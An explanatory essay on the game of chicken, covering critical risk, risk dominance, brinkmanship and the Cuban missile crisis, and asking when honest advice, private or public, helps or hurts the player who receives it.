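# Honest advice in the game of chicken and the value of appearing reckless

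## Chicken, the fear of collision, and what an adviser can disclose

Chicken is a two-player game in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The name comes from a dare in which two people drive towards each other and whoever swerves first loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. Economists and political scientists use the game to model contests in which each side wants the other to back down and both fear the same disaster. Examples include nuclear crises and price wars that could ruin both firms.

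Players in such contests usually have advisers, which creates a difficulty that the two drivers do not face. An adviser who explains to a cautious government how bad a war would be may save it from catastrophe, but may also make it easier to bully. It matters little here whether the adviser is a diplomat or an AI model. The effect of the advice depends on who hears it and how they respond, as a small table of numbers can show.

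### The payoff table and its equilibria

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, paid volunteers to play this version of chicken. Each player chooses to hold firm or yield without seeing the other's choice. (Other writers call these moves hawkish and dovish, or defect and cooperate.) Each cell lists the player's own payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival holds firm | Rival yields |
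|---|---|---|
| **Player holds firm** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Player yields** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

If both players hold firm (the top left cell), they collide, which is the worst outcome for each. The best outcome for a player is to hold firm while the other yields. Yielding alone is poor but still better than colliding.

Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, define a Nash equilibrium as a pair of strategies from which neither player can get a better outcome by switching alone. If both players yield, either could move from 7 to 9 by holding firm, so that pair is not an equilibrium. If both hold firm, they collide, and either could move from 0 to 3 by yielding, so that pair is not an equilibrium either. If one holds firm and the other yields, the firm player would drop from 9 to 7 by yielding, and the yielding player would drop from 3 to 0 by holding firm. The two pairs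 of this kind are therefore equilibria, and they are called "pure" because each player picks a move without randomizing.

Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. The payoff table doesn't determine which player gets the 9. Zagare and Slantchev point out that holding firm risks the worst outcome while yielding invites exploitation, so rationality alone cannot rule either move in or out.

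A player therefore has to estimate the probability p that the rival will hold firm. Holding firm gives the player 9 if the rival yields and 0 if the rival holds firm, an average of 9 − 9p. Yielding gives 7 if the rival also yields and 3 if the rival holds firm, an average of 7 − 4p. Holding firm is better on average when 9 − 9p is greater than 7 − 4p, which means p is below 2/5, and yielding is better when p is above 2/5.

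That threshold of 2/5 is the player's critical risk, the highest probability of meeting a firm rival at which the player will still hold firm. Holding firm gains 2 against a rival who yields (9 instead of 7) and loses 3 against a rival who holds firm (0 instead of 3). The critical risk can also be calculated as the gain divided by the gain plus the loss, or 2/(2 + 3).

An early use of the term "critical risk" is in Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), written about nuclear attack at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Ellsberg asked how likely Soviet leaders would have to think an American strike was before they preferred to strike first. The threshold works the same way in chicken, but a player who expects aggression gives way instead of attacking. A low critical risk therefore makes a player in chicken easier to push around, whereas in Ellsberg's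 problem it makes war more likely, and Ellsberg wanted American policy to raise the Soviet figure.

There is also a third, mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random and holds firm with probability 2/5. Against a rival who does this, holding firm and yielding do equally well, so neither player can gain by changing. Each earns 5.4 on average (9 × 3/5), and they collide 16% of the time. Unlike the pure equilibria, this one treats the players alike, but both would be better off if they could trust each other to yield and take 7 apiece.

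On average, people play close to the mixed equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich had 192 subjects, mainly undergraduates in Pittsburgh, play twenty rounds of this game against changing partners without any outside guidance. A point was worth a dollar. The pairs collided in 15.9% of rounds, against the predicted 16%, and the average payoff was 5.387, against 5.4. But only seven of the sixteen sessions settled near the mixed equilibrium. In the other nine, play leaned towards one of the two pure equilibria, with players on one side holding firm more often than players on the other. Subjects also had little to fear from a collision, since it meant only that they earned nothing for the round.

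### Fear of collision and dislike of risk

A cautious player is one with a low critical risk, and there are two quite different ways to get one.

Suppose the player learns that a collision would be worse than the table shows, a loss of 15 instead of zero, and changes no other belief. Holding firm against a yielding rival still gains 2, but holding firm against a firm rival now loses 18, the difference between 3 and −15. The critical risk therefore falls from 2/5 to 2/20, or 1/10.

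Now suppose the collision is back at zero but the player dislikes risk. Economists usually represent this by passing the payoffs through a curve that flattens as it rises, so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (Weinstein, 2016) uses this approach, changing how each player ranks gambles but not how they rank outcomes that are certain. The square root is a convenient curve of this kind, and it turns 9, 7, 3 and 0 into 3, 2.65, 1.73 and 0. The gain from holding firm shrinks to 0.35 while the loss is 1.73, so the critical risk is about 17%.

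In both cases the player yields sooner, and a rival who sees only this game cannot tell which kind of caution the player has. A player who cares only about average payoffs and values the collision at about −6.8 has exactly the same critical risk as the square-root player. A different gamble is needed to tell them apart. The player who fears only collisions would want at least 6 to give up a coin toss between 9 and 3, because no collision is involved, while the square-root player would accept about 5.6.

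(A technical caution applies here. Ellsberg noted that payoffs in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, already express a person's preferences among gambles as well as among outcomes. If the numbers in the table were payoffs of that sort, dislike of risk would already be in them and taking square roots would count it twice. The distinction makes sense when the numbers stand for something outside the player's head, like the dollars in the Pittsburgh experiment.)

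The difference between the two matters to an adviser. The size of the disaster is a fact, and a player can overestimate or underestimate it. Honest advice about the danger can therefore make a player bolder. If the player expects a collision to bring a loss of 15 and its true payoff is zero, correcting the belief raises the critical risk from 1/10 to 2/5. Dislike of risk isn't an error, so the most an adviser can do is show how much it lowers the player's average payoff. If the rival will hold firm with probability 1/5, holding firm would bring the player 7.2 on average and yielding 6.2. The square-root player yields anyway, giving up one point on average to avoid any chance of ending up with nothing. A principal (the player who takes the decision and whom the adviser serves) may think that worthwhile.

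Neither kind of caution rules out holding firm. Weinstein shows that risk aversion never shrinks the set of moves that rational players can justify by some belief about each other. In chicken, caution narrows the range of beliefs that justify holding firm, but a player who is sure enough that the rival will yield should still do it, however much a collision would hurt.

If only one player is afraid, that player's collision payoff is −15 while the rival's stays at zero, and both know this. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's chance of holding firm must keep the other indifferent between holding firm and yielding, so the rival now holds firm only 1/10 of the time, while the frightened player still does so 2/5 of the time. The frightened player averages 6.6 and the rival still averages 5.4. Taken literally, this means that fear helps the player who feels it. That is hard to believe of a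 real standoff, because the rival would have to yield more often purely to keep a nervous opponent indifferent. The pure equilibria also remain, and a rival who knows of the fear has an obvious reason to press for the one in which the frightened player yields.

Brinkmanship, the practice of putting pressure on a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster, depends on such a difference between the two sides. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'*, describe it as creating a risk high enough to deter the adversary but low enough for oneself to accept. If one side will bear a risk of 2/5 and the other only 1/10, a risk of 1/5 is acceptable to the first and deters the second. This assumes that someone can set the risk at the level they want. Dixit and colleagues argue that both sides lost control of it in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Using a model with parameters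 drawn from historical accounts, they estimate that the probability of nuclear war during the thirteen days was up to 60%.

### Three acts of honest advice

People call at least three different acts "honest advice", and the acts can have opposite effects on the principal.

The simplest case is private advice, which only the principal hears. Suppose the principal believes the payoff from a collision is 0, the adviser knows it is −15, and the rival will hold firm with probability 1/5. Without advice, the principal holds firm and expects an average payoff of 7.2. The true average is 4.2, because one time in five the principal loses 15. If the adviser tells the truth, the principal yields and averages 6.2. As long as the rival's behaviour stays the same, a principal who decides sensibly cannot lose on average by knowing more, since they can always ignore the information.

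When advice is public, as in a published report or testimony to a parliament, the rival hears the same truth as the principal and can change its behaviour in response. A rival who learns that the principal will yield at any chance of collision above one in ten can hold firm. If the rival is certain to do so, the principal yields and gets 3, which is less than the 4.2 the principal gets when the adviser says nothing. An adviser who tells the truth in public may therefore leave the principal worse off than one who stays silent.

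The third act is to speak truthfully to the rival on the principal's behalf, as an ambassador or negotiator does. If the rival asks whether the principal is prepared to hold out, an honest "no" is as damaging as the public report. But a spokesman's duty to the rival is different from an adviser's duty to the principal. Someone in both roles can tell the principal everything, tell the rival nothing false, and decline to answer the question about resolve (the willingness to risk a collision before yielding). Whether this works depends on what the rival infers from the refusal.

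In practice a speaker cannot always choose one act and avoid the others. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* mentions a model by other researchers in which a democratic leader addresses the country's own citizens and a foreign power with a single message. The leader would prefer to inform the citizens privately but cannot. In Baliga and Sjöström's own model, privacy would be useless to the speaker, who knows one player's private costs, has a different agenda from that player, and can influence that player only by stirring up the rival in public.

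What the adviser discloses matters as well as who hears it. Suppose each player would lose 15 in a collision and neither knew it. If both kept playing the mixed equilibrium of the original table, they would average only 3.0 each, because they would collide in 16% of their meetings and lose 15 each time. A public announcement of the loss cuts both critical risks to 1/10. In the new mixed equilibrium they collide 1% of the time and average 6.6. Most of the benefit here comes from the rival hearing the truth. The disclosure in the earlier example did harm because it showed that one player was more frightened than the other.

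### Four answers

Honesty about the danger, or about the player's own fear, may weaken the player it is meant to help. Cold War strategists argued that a player often gains by looking more reckless than they are. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg observed that threats are implausible because carrying them out would hurt the person who makes them, and suggested remedies that include binding oneself irrevocably and appearing irrational. In Baliga and Sjöström's version of chicken, a public message from a pacifist who knows a player's private costs makes the rival more aggressive, and the player loses while the rival gains. Sorokin and Winter's *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) offers the main argument for candour in private. It finds that when two evenly matched sides each come to judge their own stakes more accurately,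 without the other side learning what they know, a confrontation is more likely to end before disaster and both sides do better on average. An adviser can also serve both players as a go-between, privately suggesting a move to each using odds that both know. In Duffy and Feltovich's table, this can raise the average payoff from 5.4 to 6⅓.

Some of these answers are compatible. A player can take candid advice in private and still feign resolve in public, acting willing to run more risk than they really are. But this may fail if the rival can work out the truth and knows that the adviser always tells it, because the rival can then infer the advice without overhearing it.

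## The case for looking reckless

In the late 1950s Ellsberg, the economist Thomas Schelling and the physicist Herman Kahn all worked at RAND on how to make threats believable, a problem that nuclear weapons had made acute. A country that carries out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power brings about its own destruction, so a rival who thinks its leaders are sane has little reason to believe the threat. Most of the solutions they discussed involve seeming less able or less willing to stop than a sensible player would be.

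### Giving up the chance to yield

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treats international conflict as a form of bargaining in which players use the threat of force more than force itself. A player can gain by giving up choices. An army can stretch a "trip wire" across an enemy's path, so that an advance commits the defender to fight. A government can stake its national honour on a threat, or hand control of the weapons to whoever has the strongest resolve. Keeping a milder option can weaken the threat, because the rival will expect the threatener to take it.

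Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) describes a driver in a game of chicken who arrives drunk, puts on very dark glasses and throws the steering wheel out of the window as soon as the car is going fast. Kahn adds that this driver has a problem if the rival isn't watching or does the same thing.

*Lecture 9* (Slantchev, 2005), notes for an introductory course at the University of California, San Diego, describes two problems with throwing out the steering wheel to win a game of chicken. First, the commitment works only if the rival knows about it, so the rival's best defence is to cut off communication. A driver who visibly puts on a blindfold cannot see the wheel fly out, and the other driver, knowing this, has the last chance to swerve. Second, if both drivers throw out their wheels, they are certain to crash. Slantchev suspects that most players would therefore keep a hidden way out and expect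 the rival to have one too. Each then has a reason to press on, and they may still collide.

Seeming irrational works differently, because a threat has no hold on someone who cannot understand it. Schelling observed that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. Slantchev's example is a child who pretends not to hear a parent calling. Richard Nixon said in 1968 that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war. In an internal study that the Associated Press reported thirty years later, the American nuclear command warned that "it hurts to portray ourselves as too fully rational and cool-headed". But Slantchev points out that the rival knows why a sane player would want to look mad, and will discount the performance.

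A player who only wants to avoid looking timid can hide the point at which they would give way, without acting reckless. INFORMS's *Budgets and brinksmanship* (2011), an article from the American operations research society about that year's debt-ceiling negotiations, gives the example of a driver whom everyone knows will swerve two seconds before impact. The rival plans to swerve at 1.9 seconds and wins. If both drivers know each other's limits and keep choosing to swerve slightly later than the other, they eventually leave it too late for the brakes to work.

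These tactics raise different problems for an honest adviser. The driver without a steering wheel truthfully shows that he cannot turn, and the driver who conceals a limit says nothing false. Only feigning madness or boasting of resolve that the player lacks requires deception.

### Why the payoff table does not settle it

All of this assumes that a rival takes advantage of a player who is known to be afraid, which does not follow from the payoff table. In the mixed equilibrium, lowering one player's collision payoff to −15 reduces how often the rival holds firm from 40% to 10%.

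That 10% is the rate that leaves the frightened player indifferent between the two moves, and the rival's payoffs do not enter the calculation. The equilibrium does not represent a rival noticing fear and pressing harder.

This balance is also fragile. If the rival holds firm 11% of the time instead of 10%, the frightened player averages 6.56 by yielding and 6.36 by holding firm, and so should always yield. The rival should then always hold firm. If the rival holds firm only 9% of the time, the frightened player should always hold firm, and the rival should then yield. Small errors therefore push the players towards one of the two pure equilibria.

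John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance, a rule for choosing between equilibria. For each equilibrium, the rule multiplies the amount one player would lose by departing from it alone by the amount the other would lose by doing the same. The equilibrium with the larger product is the safer one for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

The equilibrium in which the frightened player yields is risk dominant because the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is larger there. The frightened player would lose 18 by holding firm, as their payoff would fall from 3 to −15, and the rival would lose 2 by yielding, as the rival's payoff would fall from 9 to 7. The product is 36. In the equilibrium where the rival yields, the frightened player would lose 2 by yielding and the rival would lose 3 by holding firm, so the product is 6.

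The same numbers can be interpreted in terms of beliefs. The frightened player yields whenever they put the chance of meeting a firm rival above 1/10, which covers nine-tenths of the possible beliefs. The rival holds firm at any belief below 2/5. If each player acted on a belief picked at random, the frightened player would back down before a firm rival 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), and the reverse would happen 6% of the time. Both would yield 54% of the time, and they would collide 4% of the time.

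The rule favours one player only if the players differ. The products are 6 and 6 in the original table, and 36 and 36 if both players would lose 15 in a collision. Dislike of risk works in the same direction as fear of collision. When the square-root player faces an ordinary rival, the product is about 3.5 for the equilibrium in which the square-root player yields and 1.1 for the other.

Risk dominance is a plausible rule for what uncertain players will do, but it cannot prove that a real rival will exploit fear. Moving first gives a firmer result. If the rival visibly holds firm before the frightened player chooses, the frightened player yields, because yielding gives 3 and holding firm gives −15. An irrevocable commitment has the same effect. But if the frightened player throws out the wheel first, the rival yields, because yielding gives 3 and holding firm gives 0. With perfect commitment,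 whoever commits first has the advantage, however frightened they are.

Fear makes a difference again as soon as anyone doubts the commitment. The frightened player will yield to a threat that is 11% likely to be real, while the ordinary rival will not yield until the probability passes 40%.

### How much doubt a player needs

A player can benefit from the rival's doubt without being reckless. Suppose the rival believes that, with probability r, the player is a reckless type who never yields. Otherwise the player is ordinary and has the payoffs in the original table. The rival's critical risk is 2/5.

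If r is 1/5, the suspicion doesn't raise the ordinary player's average payoff in the mixed equilibrium. The rival is indifferent when the total chance of meeting a firm opponent is 2/5. The reckless type already supplies half of that, so the ordinary player holds firm only a quarter of the time (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/4 = 2/5). The rival still holds firm 40% of the time, and the ordinary player still averages 5.4. The same is true for any r below 2/5, because the reputation only replaces firmness that the player would have shown anyway.

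When r is above 2/5, the possibility of facing the reckless type is enough on its own to make the rival yield, so the ordinary player can hold firm every time and get 9.

Suppose instead that the rival is the frightened one, with a critical risk of 1/10. The threshold falls too, so a doubt of just over 10% is enough to raise the player's payoff from 5.4 to 9. Ellsberg's analysis of blackmail relied on the same reasoning, that a threat can work without being certain if the victim thinks its probability exceeds their critical risk. This is the best argument that being known to be afraid is a disadvantage, because a bluff that an ordinary player would ignore is enough to move a frightened one.

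A player can also seem more likely to be reckless by holding firm. If r is 1/5 and players hold firm 40% of the time, half of those who hold firm are reckless types. An observer who knows these odds and sees a player hold firm once should raise the estimated chance that the player is reckless from 20% to 50%. That is above the threshold, so the observer should yield in the next contest. Ordinary players who foresee this have more reason to hold firm in the first contest, but the more often they do so, the weaker the evidence that a player who holds firm is reckless.

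The advantage also depends on only one player appearing reckless. Suppose each player thinks the other is 45% likely to be reckless. Ordinary players then yield and expect an average payoff of 5.2, slightly less than the 5.4 they would expect without these suspicions. If neither player is actually reckless, both yield and get 7. But if the suspicions are accurate, both players are reckless about 20% of the time, and they collide.

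### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling had another answer, which does not require anyone to seem mad. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* (1966) that Dixit and colleagues quote, he imagined two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. If one falls, both do, so neither can credibly threaten to jump. If the edge is clearly defined and the footing is firm, a climber who approaches it poses no danger. But with loose pebbles and gusts of wind, either climber can frighten the other by standing near the edge, because either might slip.

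Slantchev retells a chess example from Schelling. The players agree that if one side's knight and the other side's queen have both crossed the middle of the board, both players suffer a disaster worse than losing. Sensible players will never bring this about, because whoever moved the second piece across would be choosing the disaster. Schelling then changed the rule so that a referee rolls a die when both pieces are across. If a one comes up, the disaster strikes. Otherwise play continues, and the referee rolls again after the next move. A player might now reasonably cross the line, or refuse to retreat, and the rival has to decide how many rolls to risk.

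A threatener can create a real risk of disaster and leave the outcome partly outside anyone's control. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". It lets a cautious government threaten a disaster it would never choose. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, stresses that leaders who do this may be very reluctant to raise the risk, and continue only because they are even more reluctant to back down.

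Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would run if it were sure of winning otherwise. If w is the payoff from winning, s the cost of submitting and d the cost of disaster, resolve is (w + s)/(w + d). In the payoff table of chicken, winning is worth 9, submitting 3 and collision 0, so s is −3 and resolve is 6/9, or two-thirds. If a collision is worth −15, resolve falls to 6/24, or a quarter. Both figures are higher than the critical risks of 2/5 and 1/10 because a player who yields here is certain to end up with 3, whereas in the original game the rival might have yielded as well.

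If both sides know who has more resolve, there is no crisis. The less resolute state can see that it will eventually have to concede, so it backs down at once, and neither side risks disaster. Known fear leads to defeat more clearly here than in the mixed equilibrium.

Crises arise when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Powell compares them to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The state willing to bid higher wins, but both sides bear the risk that builds up before the loser drops out. The more resolute a state looks to its rival, the better it does on average, because the rival gives up sooner.

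Even so, the states run risks that are small compared with their resolve. In Powell's main example, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of about 1.5%. It would accept a 10% risk if that guaranteed victory, but each small increase in risk only slightly raises the chance that the rival will quit.

### When greater resolve does not pay

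Looking resolute and being resolute have different effects. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) models a crisis as a series of moves between two states, neither of which knows how much risk the other will bear. Each can submit or escalate, and escalating raises the chance that the crisis runs out of control. Powell solved for the equilibria in which each state makes its best move given what it has learned so far about the other.

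Powell found that the more resolute state may lose a crisis. As a state's resolve increases, it may even become less likely to win and may do worse on average. Reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable. Powell also found that crises are less likely to occur over severe conflicts of interest than over milder ones.

The payoff table suggests why resolve can hurt the player who has it. In the mixed equilibrium, when one player fears a collision less, the rival holds firm more often, and the first player does worse on average. The states in Powell's model take turns and learn as they go, so the mechanism may differ, but the result is similar.

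This weakens the simple argument for bravado but doesn't overturn it. The 2003 model assumes that a crisis gets steadily more dangerous and that each state only decides when to stop. The 1988 model has a different sequence of moves and different assumptions about what the states can learn. Being thought resolute is valuable in the 2003 model, but actually having more resolve can be a disadvantage in the 1988 model. A player advised to look tougher would need to know which model is closer to their own situation, and neither provides a way to tell.

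Time also affects what the players believe. Powell's *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*, a chapter of a 1990 book, models a crisis that can run for any number of steps. States generally become less likely to escalate as the crisis goes on, and each grows more confident that the other is resolute. If both are irresolute, they become more mistaken about each other the longer they hold out.

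### Thirteen days as a game of chicken

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case of brinkmanship. Dixit and colleagues model it as a game of chicken with thirteen steps, one for each day from 16 to 28 October 1962. American aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a blockade on 22 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles.

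Each day, each side either concedes or defies. If one side concedes alone, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both concede, each gets 0. If neither concedes, war breaks out with a probability that rises from 1% on the first day to 100% on the last. If war doesn't break out, the game moves to the next day. In a war, each side loses its own amount C, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 and is known only to that side. A side whose C is below 1 prefers war to conceding, so it never concedes. Ten per cent of possible players are reckless in this sense.

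Each day has a threshold for C above which a side concedes, so sides with a high C concede early. On the last day there is a 16% chance that the rival concedes. A side that defies gains 1 if the rival concedes, and loses C instead of 1 if the rival does not. A side is indifferent when its C equals 1 + 0.16/0.84, or about 1.19, and should concede if its C is higher. The authors then work backwards to the first day.

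The table gives figures for six of the days from the 2019 version by Dixit and colleagues. The last column follows from their thresholds and shows the probability that a side that has held out until that morning is one that will never concede.

| October 1962 | Risk of war if neither side concedes | Chance that each side concedes | Chance of war that day, if the crisis gets that far | Chance that a remaining side will never concede |
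|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 1.5% | 1% | 10% |
| 22 | 10% | 14.3% | 7.3% | 20% |
| 24 | 20% | 18.2% | 13.4% | 28% |
| 26 | 50% | 22.7% | 29.9% | 43% |
| 27 | 75% | 21.4% | 46.4% | 56% |
| 28 | 100% | 16.0% | 70.6% | 71% |

The chance of war on 27 October is close to even. On that day Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, and one of Kennedy's advisers said they had only one more day. The last column shows how reputations change. As bluffers drop out, a side that is still holding out looks more and more like one that cannot be moved.

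Dixit and colleagues also report a cumulative probability of war of 58% for the whole crisis. By their own thresholds, that is too high if it means the chance of war as of the first morning. A crisis lasts beyond 21 October only if C is below about 5.05 for both sides, which happens roughly a quarter of the time. Multiplying the daily figures through gives a total of about 16%. The two calculations agree for the first three days and then diverge. The figures in the table are unaffected, since each applies only if the crisis has lasted until that day.

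The authors acknowledge that their inputs are guesses, although they chose the middle of the range to fit Kennedy's own estimate. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began, and others attribute to him a later estimate of "between one out of three and even". Ellsberg, who served on a working group during the crisis, and his immediate superiors put the chance between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They thought American nuclear superiority left any rational Khrushchev no choice but to back down. Ellsberg later concluded that the higher estimates were right, because junior staff had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

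The history offers some support for looking firm. Dixit and colleagues think Khrushchev may have gambled on putting missiles in Cuba partly because he judged Kennedy weak after their meeting in Vienna and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. On 26 October he sent a conciliatory private letter, then raised his demands. He seems to have been encouraged that the American navy was enforcing the blockade gently and that the columnist Walter Lippmann had publicly suggested trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba.

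The Soviet Union was bluffing too. Before Kennedy's speech on 22 October, the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, had decided not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was ready to withdraw in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but agreed to look for better terms first. Soviet officials remained defiant in public, and the Americans knew nothing of the decision. The bluff may have helped to win a secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey. These were obsolete and the United States already wanted them out, so the Soviet Union accepted several more days of rising risk for a small gain.

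Appearing out of control has a further drawback, because a threat works only if yielding ends the danger. Schelling pointed out that a threat to destroy a rival implies a promise not to do so if the rival complies. Dixit and colleagues note that Curtis LeMay, the head of the American air force, still wanted to attack Cuba after the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw. If Soviet leaders had thought that Kennedy could not restrain men like him, they would have had little reason to give in.

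### Who makes the final choice

Chance may matter less in these crises than Schelling thought. Unlike a climber slipping off a cliff, a government has to choose to launch its missiles, even after an accident. If retaliation is suicidal, a rational leader will not choose it. Pauly and McDermott develop this objection in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* and trace a version of it to an article Powell wrote in 1985. Powell argued that if escalation stays rational, limited attacks stay limited, so the only remaining threat is that someone will act irrationally. If that is implausible, the threat no longer contains any element of chance.

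During the missile crisis, an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and LeMay, without Kennedy's authorization, sent nuclear bombers past the points where they normally turned back. These events could lead to war only if someone decided to respond with force, and Khrushchev decided to protest to Kennedy instead. In the model of Dixit and colleagues, however, events like these raise the daily probability of war automatically.

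Pauly and McDermott accept that leaders still choose, but argue that the uncertainty lies in how they do it. In their account, leaders may overreact to accidents, lose control of their own anger or fear, or mistake the actions of a rival's subordinates for deliberate policy. A rival can worry about this without thinking the leader is mad. Frightened and humiliated people sometimes do things they would have ruled out a week earlier, and neither side can be sure how the other will react.

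Pauly and McDermott defend brinkmanship by proposing a different source for its risk, which also reduces the need to pretend to be reckless. If ordinary human unpredictability makes a nuclear threat frightening, a calm leader in a serious crisis already has some leverage. Feigning madness would add leverage only if the rival could not tell the act from the ordinary danger. Pauly and McDermott do not quantify these effects, so their account does not show whether the added leverage would be worth the added risk.

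The objection is also weaker where leaders have delegated the choice. On 27 October the American navy was pursuing a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the account that Dixit and colleagues call standard, firing required the agreement of three officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. In a more recent account, the captain thought he was under attack when American planes dropped flares, and ordered the crew to dive and prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov was still outside because a signal officer had got stuck in the hatchway with a searchlight. He saw an American destroyer signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order. In both accounts, officers on the submarine made the choices, without Kennedy or Khrushchev.

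## What happens when the rival hears the advice

A bluff works only while the rival cannot tell what the player would really do. Someone who knows the player well and speaks publicly can end the bluff. Baliga and Sjöström work out when such a speaker can change what two rivals do and who gains as a result.

### Cutoffs without a speaker

In the model, players A and B choose at the same moment whether to hold firm or yield. If both yield, each gets 0. If only one yields, that player loses d and the other gains μ (mu). Holding firm also has a cost, c, whatever the rival does. Each player knows their own cost but only the range the rival's cost comes from.

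The game is chicken when μ is larger than d, because a player then has more reason to hold firm the likelier the rival is to yield. Suppose d is 1, μ is 3, and every cost between 0 and 4 is equally likely. A player's own payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds firm | Rival yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds firm** | −c | 3 − c |
| **Player yields** | −1 | 0 |

A player with a cost below 1 does better by holding firm whatever the rival does, and so is a reckless type. A player with a cost above 3 always yields. If the cost c is between 1 and 3, the choice depends on p, the chance that the rival holds firm. Holding firm gives an average payoff of 3(1 − p) − c and yielding gives −p, so holding firm is better when c is less than 3 − 2p.

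Each player therefore has a cutoff, the highest cost at which they will hold firm. A rival with a cutoff of x holds firm with probability x/4, and the best reply is a cutoff of 3 − x/2. Each player's cutoff is the best reply to the other's when both equal 2. Each player then holds firm half the time, and they collide in 25% of their meetings. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this version of chicken, unlike the original, has only one equilibrium as long as the players are uncertain enough about each other's costs.

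### The peace rally

The game now includes a speaker who knows A's cost but not B's. Before the players move, the speaker sends one public message, which nobody can check and which has no direct effect on payoffs. Both players know what the speaker wants. A pacifist speaker shares A's gains and losses, but sees the cost of holding firm as so high (more than 4 in this example) that the speaker would rather A lose to a firm rival than win.

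A already knows the cost, so the message matters to A only because B hears it too. Messages can change play only if one of them makes B more likely to hold firm than the other does. In chicken, that message also makes A more likely to yield. A warmonger wants A to hold firm and B to yield, so it never sends that message and always sends the other. The players therefore learn nothing from the warmonger's message and ignore it. A pacifist also dislikes making B bolder, but will accept that to make A back down.

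Baliga and Sjöström call this message a "peace rally". Their example is Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which proposed during the Cold War that the country disarm unilaterally, even if that meant giving in to communism. The pacifist holds a rally only if it will change A's move.

After a rally, B knows that A will yield, so B holds firm if B's cost is at most 3, which is the case three-quarters of the time. Given those odds, A's cutoff for holding firm is 3 − 2 × 3/4, or 1.5, so a rally can frighten A into yielding if A's cost is above 1.5. The pacifist has no reason to hold a rally if A's cost is so high that A would yield anyway.

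B also learns from the absence of a rally that A is either too tough to frighten, with a cost of 1.5 or less, or timid enough to yield unprompted. The pacifist holds a rally when A's cost is between 1.5 and y, A's cutoff when there is no rally. B's cutoff without a rally, x, depends on the share of the remaining A players who are tough, and y equals 3 − x/2. Solving these two conditions gives a y of about 1.92 and an x of about 2.16, so rallies happen in about 10% of cases. When there is no rally, B puts the chance that A will hold firm at 42%, compared with 50% when there is no speaker, and so becomes bolder.

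| | No speaker | Pacifist speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold firm | 25% | 20% |
| A holds firm, B yields | 25% | 17% |
| A yields, B holds firm | 25% | 36% |
| Both yield | 25% | 27% |
| A's average payoff | 0 | −0.12 |
| B's average payoff | 0 | 0.27 |

There are fewer collisions, and every type of B does better, with or without a rally, but every type of A does worse than without the speaker. If A's cost is 1.7, A would have held firm and averaged −0.2, but after the rally A yields and averages −0.75. If A's cost is 1, the pacifist never holds a rally, yet A's average still falls from 0.5 to 0.38 because B is bolder. The pacifist gains only when A's cost is between 1.5 and 2, which is one case in eight. In all other cases A would have made the same move anyway, and the pacifist has only encouraged B.

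Baliga and Sjöström prove that public talk can hurt A, but not that it must, because there is always an equilibrium in which the players ignore the speaker. Their pacifist also isn't an adviser in the usual sense, since the pacifist doesn't serve A and chooses when to speak in order to make A give in.

### Publishing the truth every time

An honest adviser who always announced A's exact cost, c, would have a different effect. If c is below 1.5, B knows that A would hold firm even if B did so three-quarters of the time. B then holds firm only when reckless, which happens a quarter of the time. The announcement raises A's average payoff from 1.5 − c to 2.25 − c.

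If the announced cost is above 2.5, A will yield even if only a reckless B holds firm. B then holds firm three-quarters of the time, and A's average payoff falls from −0.5 to −0.75. When the cost is between 1.5 and 2.5, the announcement leaves two pure equilibria, as in ordinary chicken. In one, A holds firm and B usually yields, and in the other, A yields and B usually holds firm.

A's payoff, averaged over all possible costs, is about 0.09 if every unsettled case goes against A and 0.34 if every one goes A's way, compared with 0 when there is no speaker. The collision rate falls to between 9% and 16%. In this example, full public honesty helps resolute players more than it hurts frightened ones, so a player who had to choose a policy before knowing their own cost would prefer it to silence.

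A player who later learns that they have a lot to lose would like the adviser to stay quiet. But if tough players publish their advice and timid ones don't, B can infer from silence that the player is timid.

### When each side arms from fear

Exchanging the two numbers makes the gain from holding firm against a rival who yields 1, and the loss from yielding to a rival who holds firm 3. The game is then no longer chicken. The more likely the rival is to hold firm, the more reason a player now has to hold firm too, as when two countries arm because each thinks the other will. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), a summary of the research for general readers, gives Schelling's example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so for fear that the other will shoot first.

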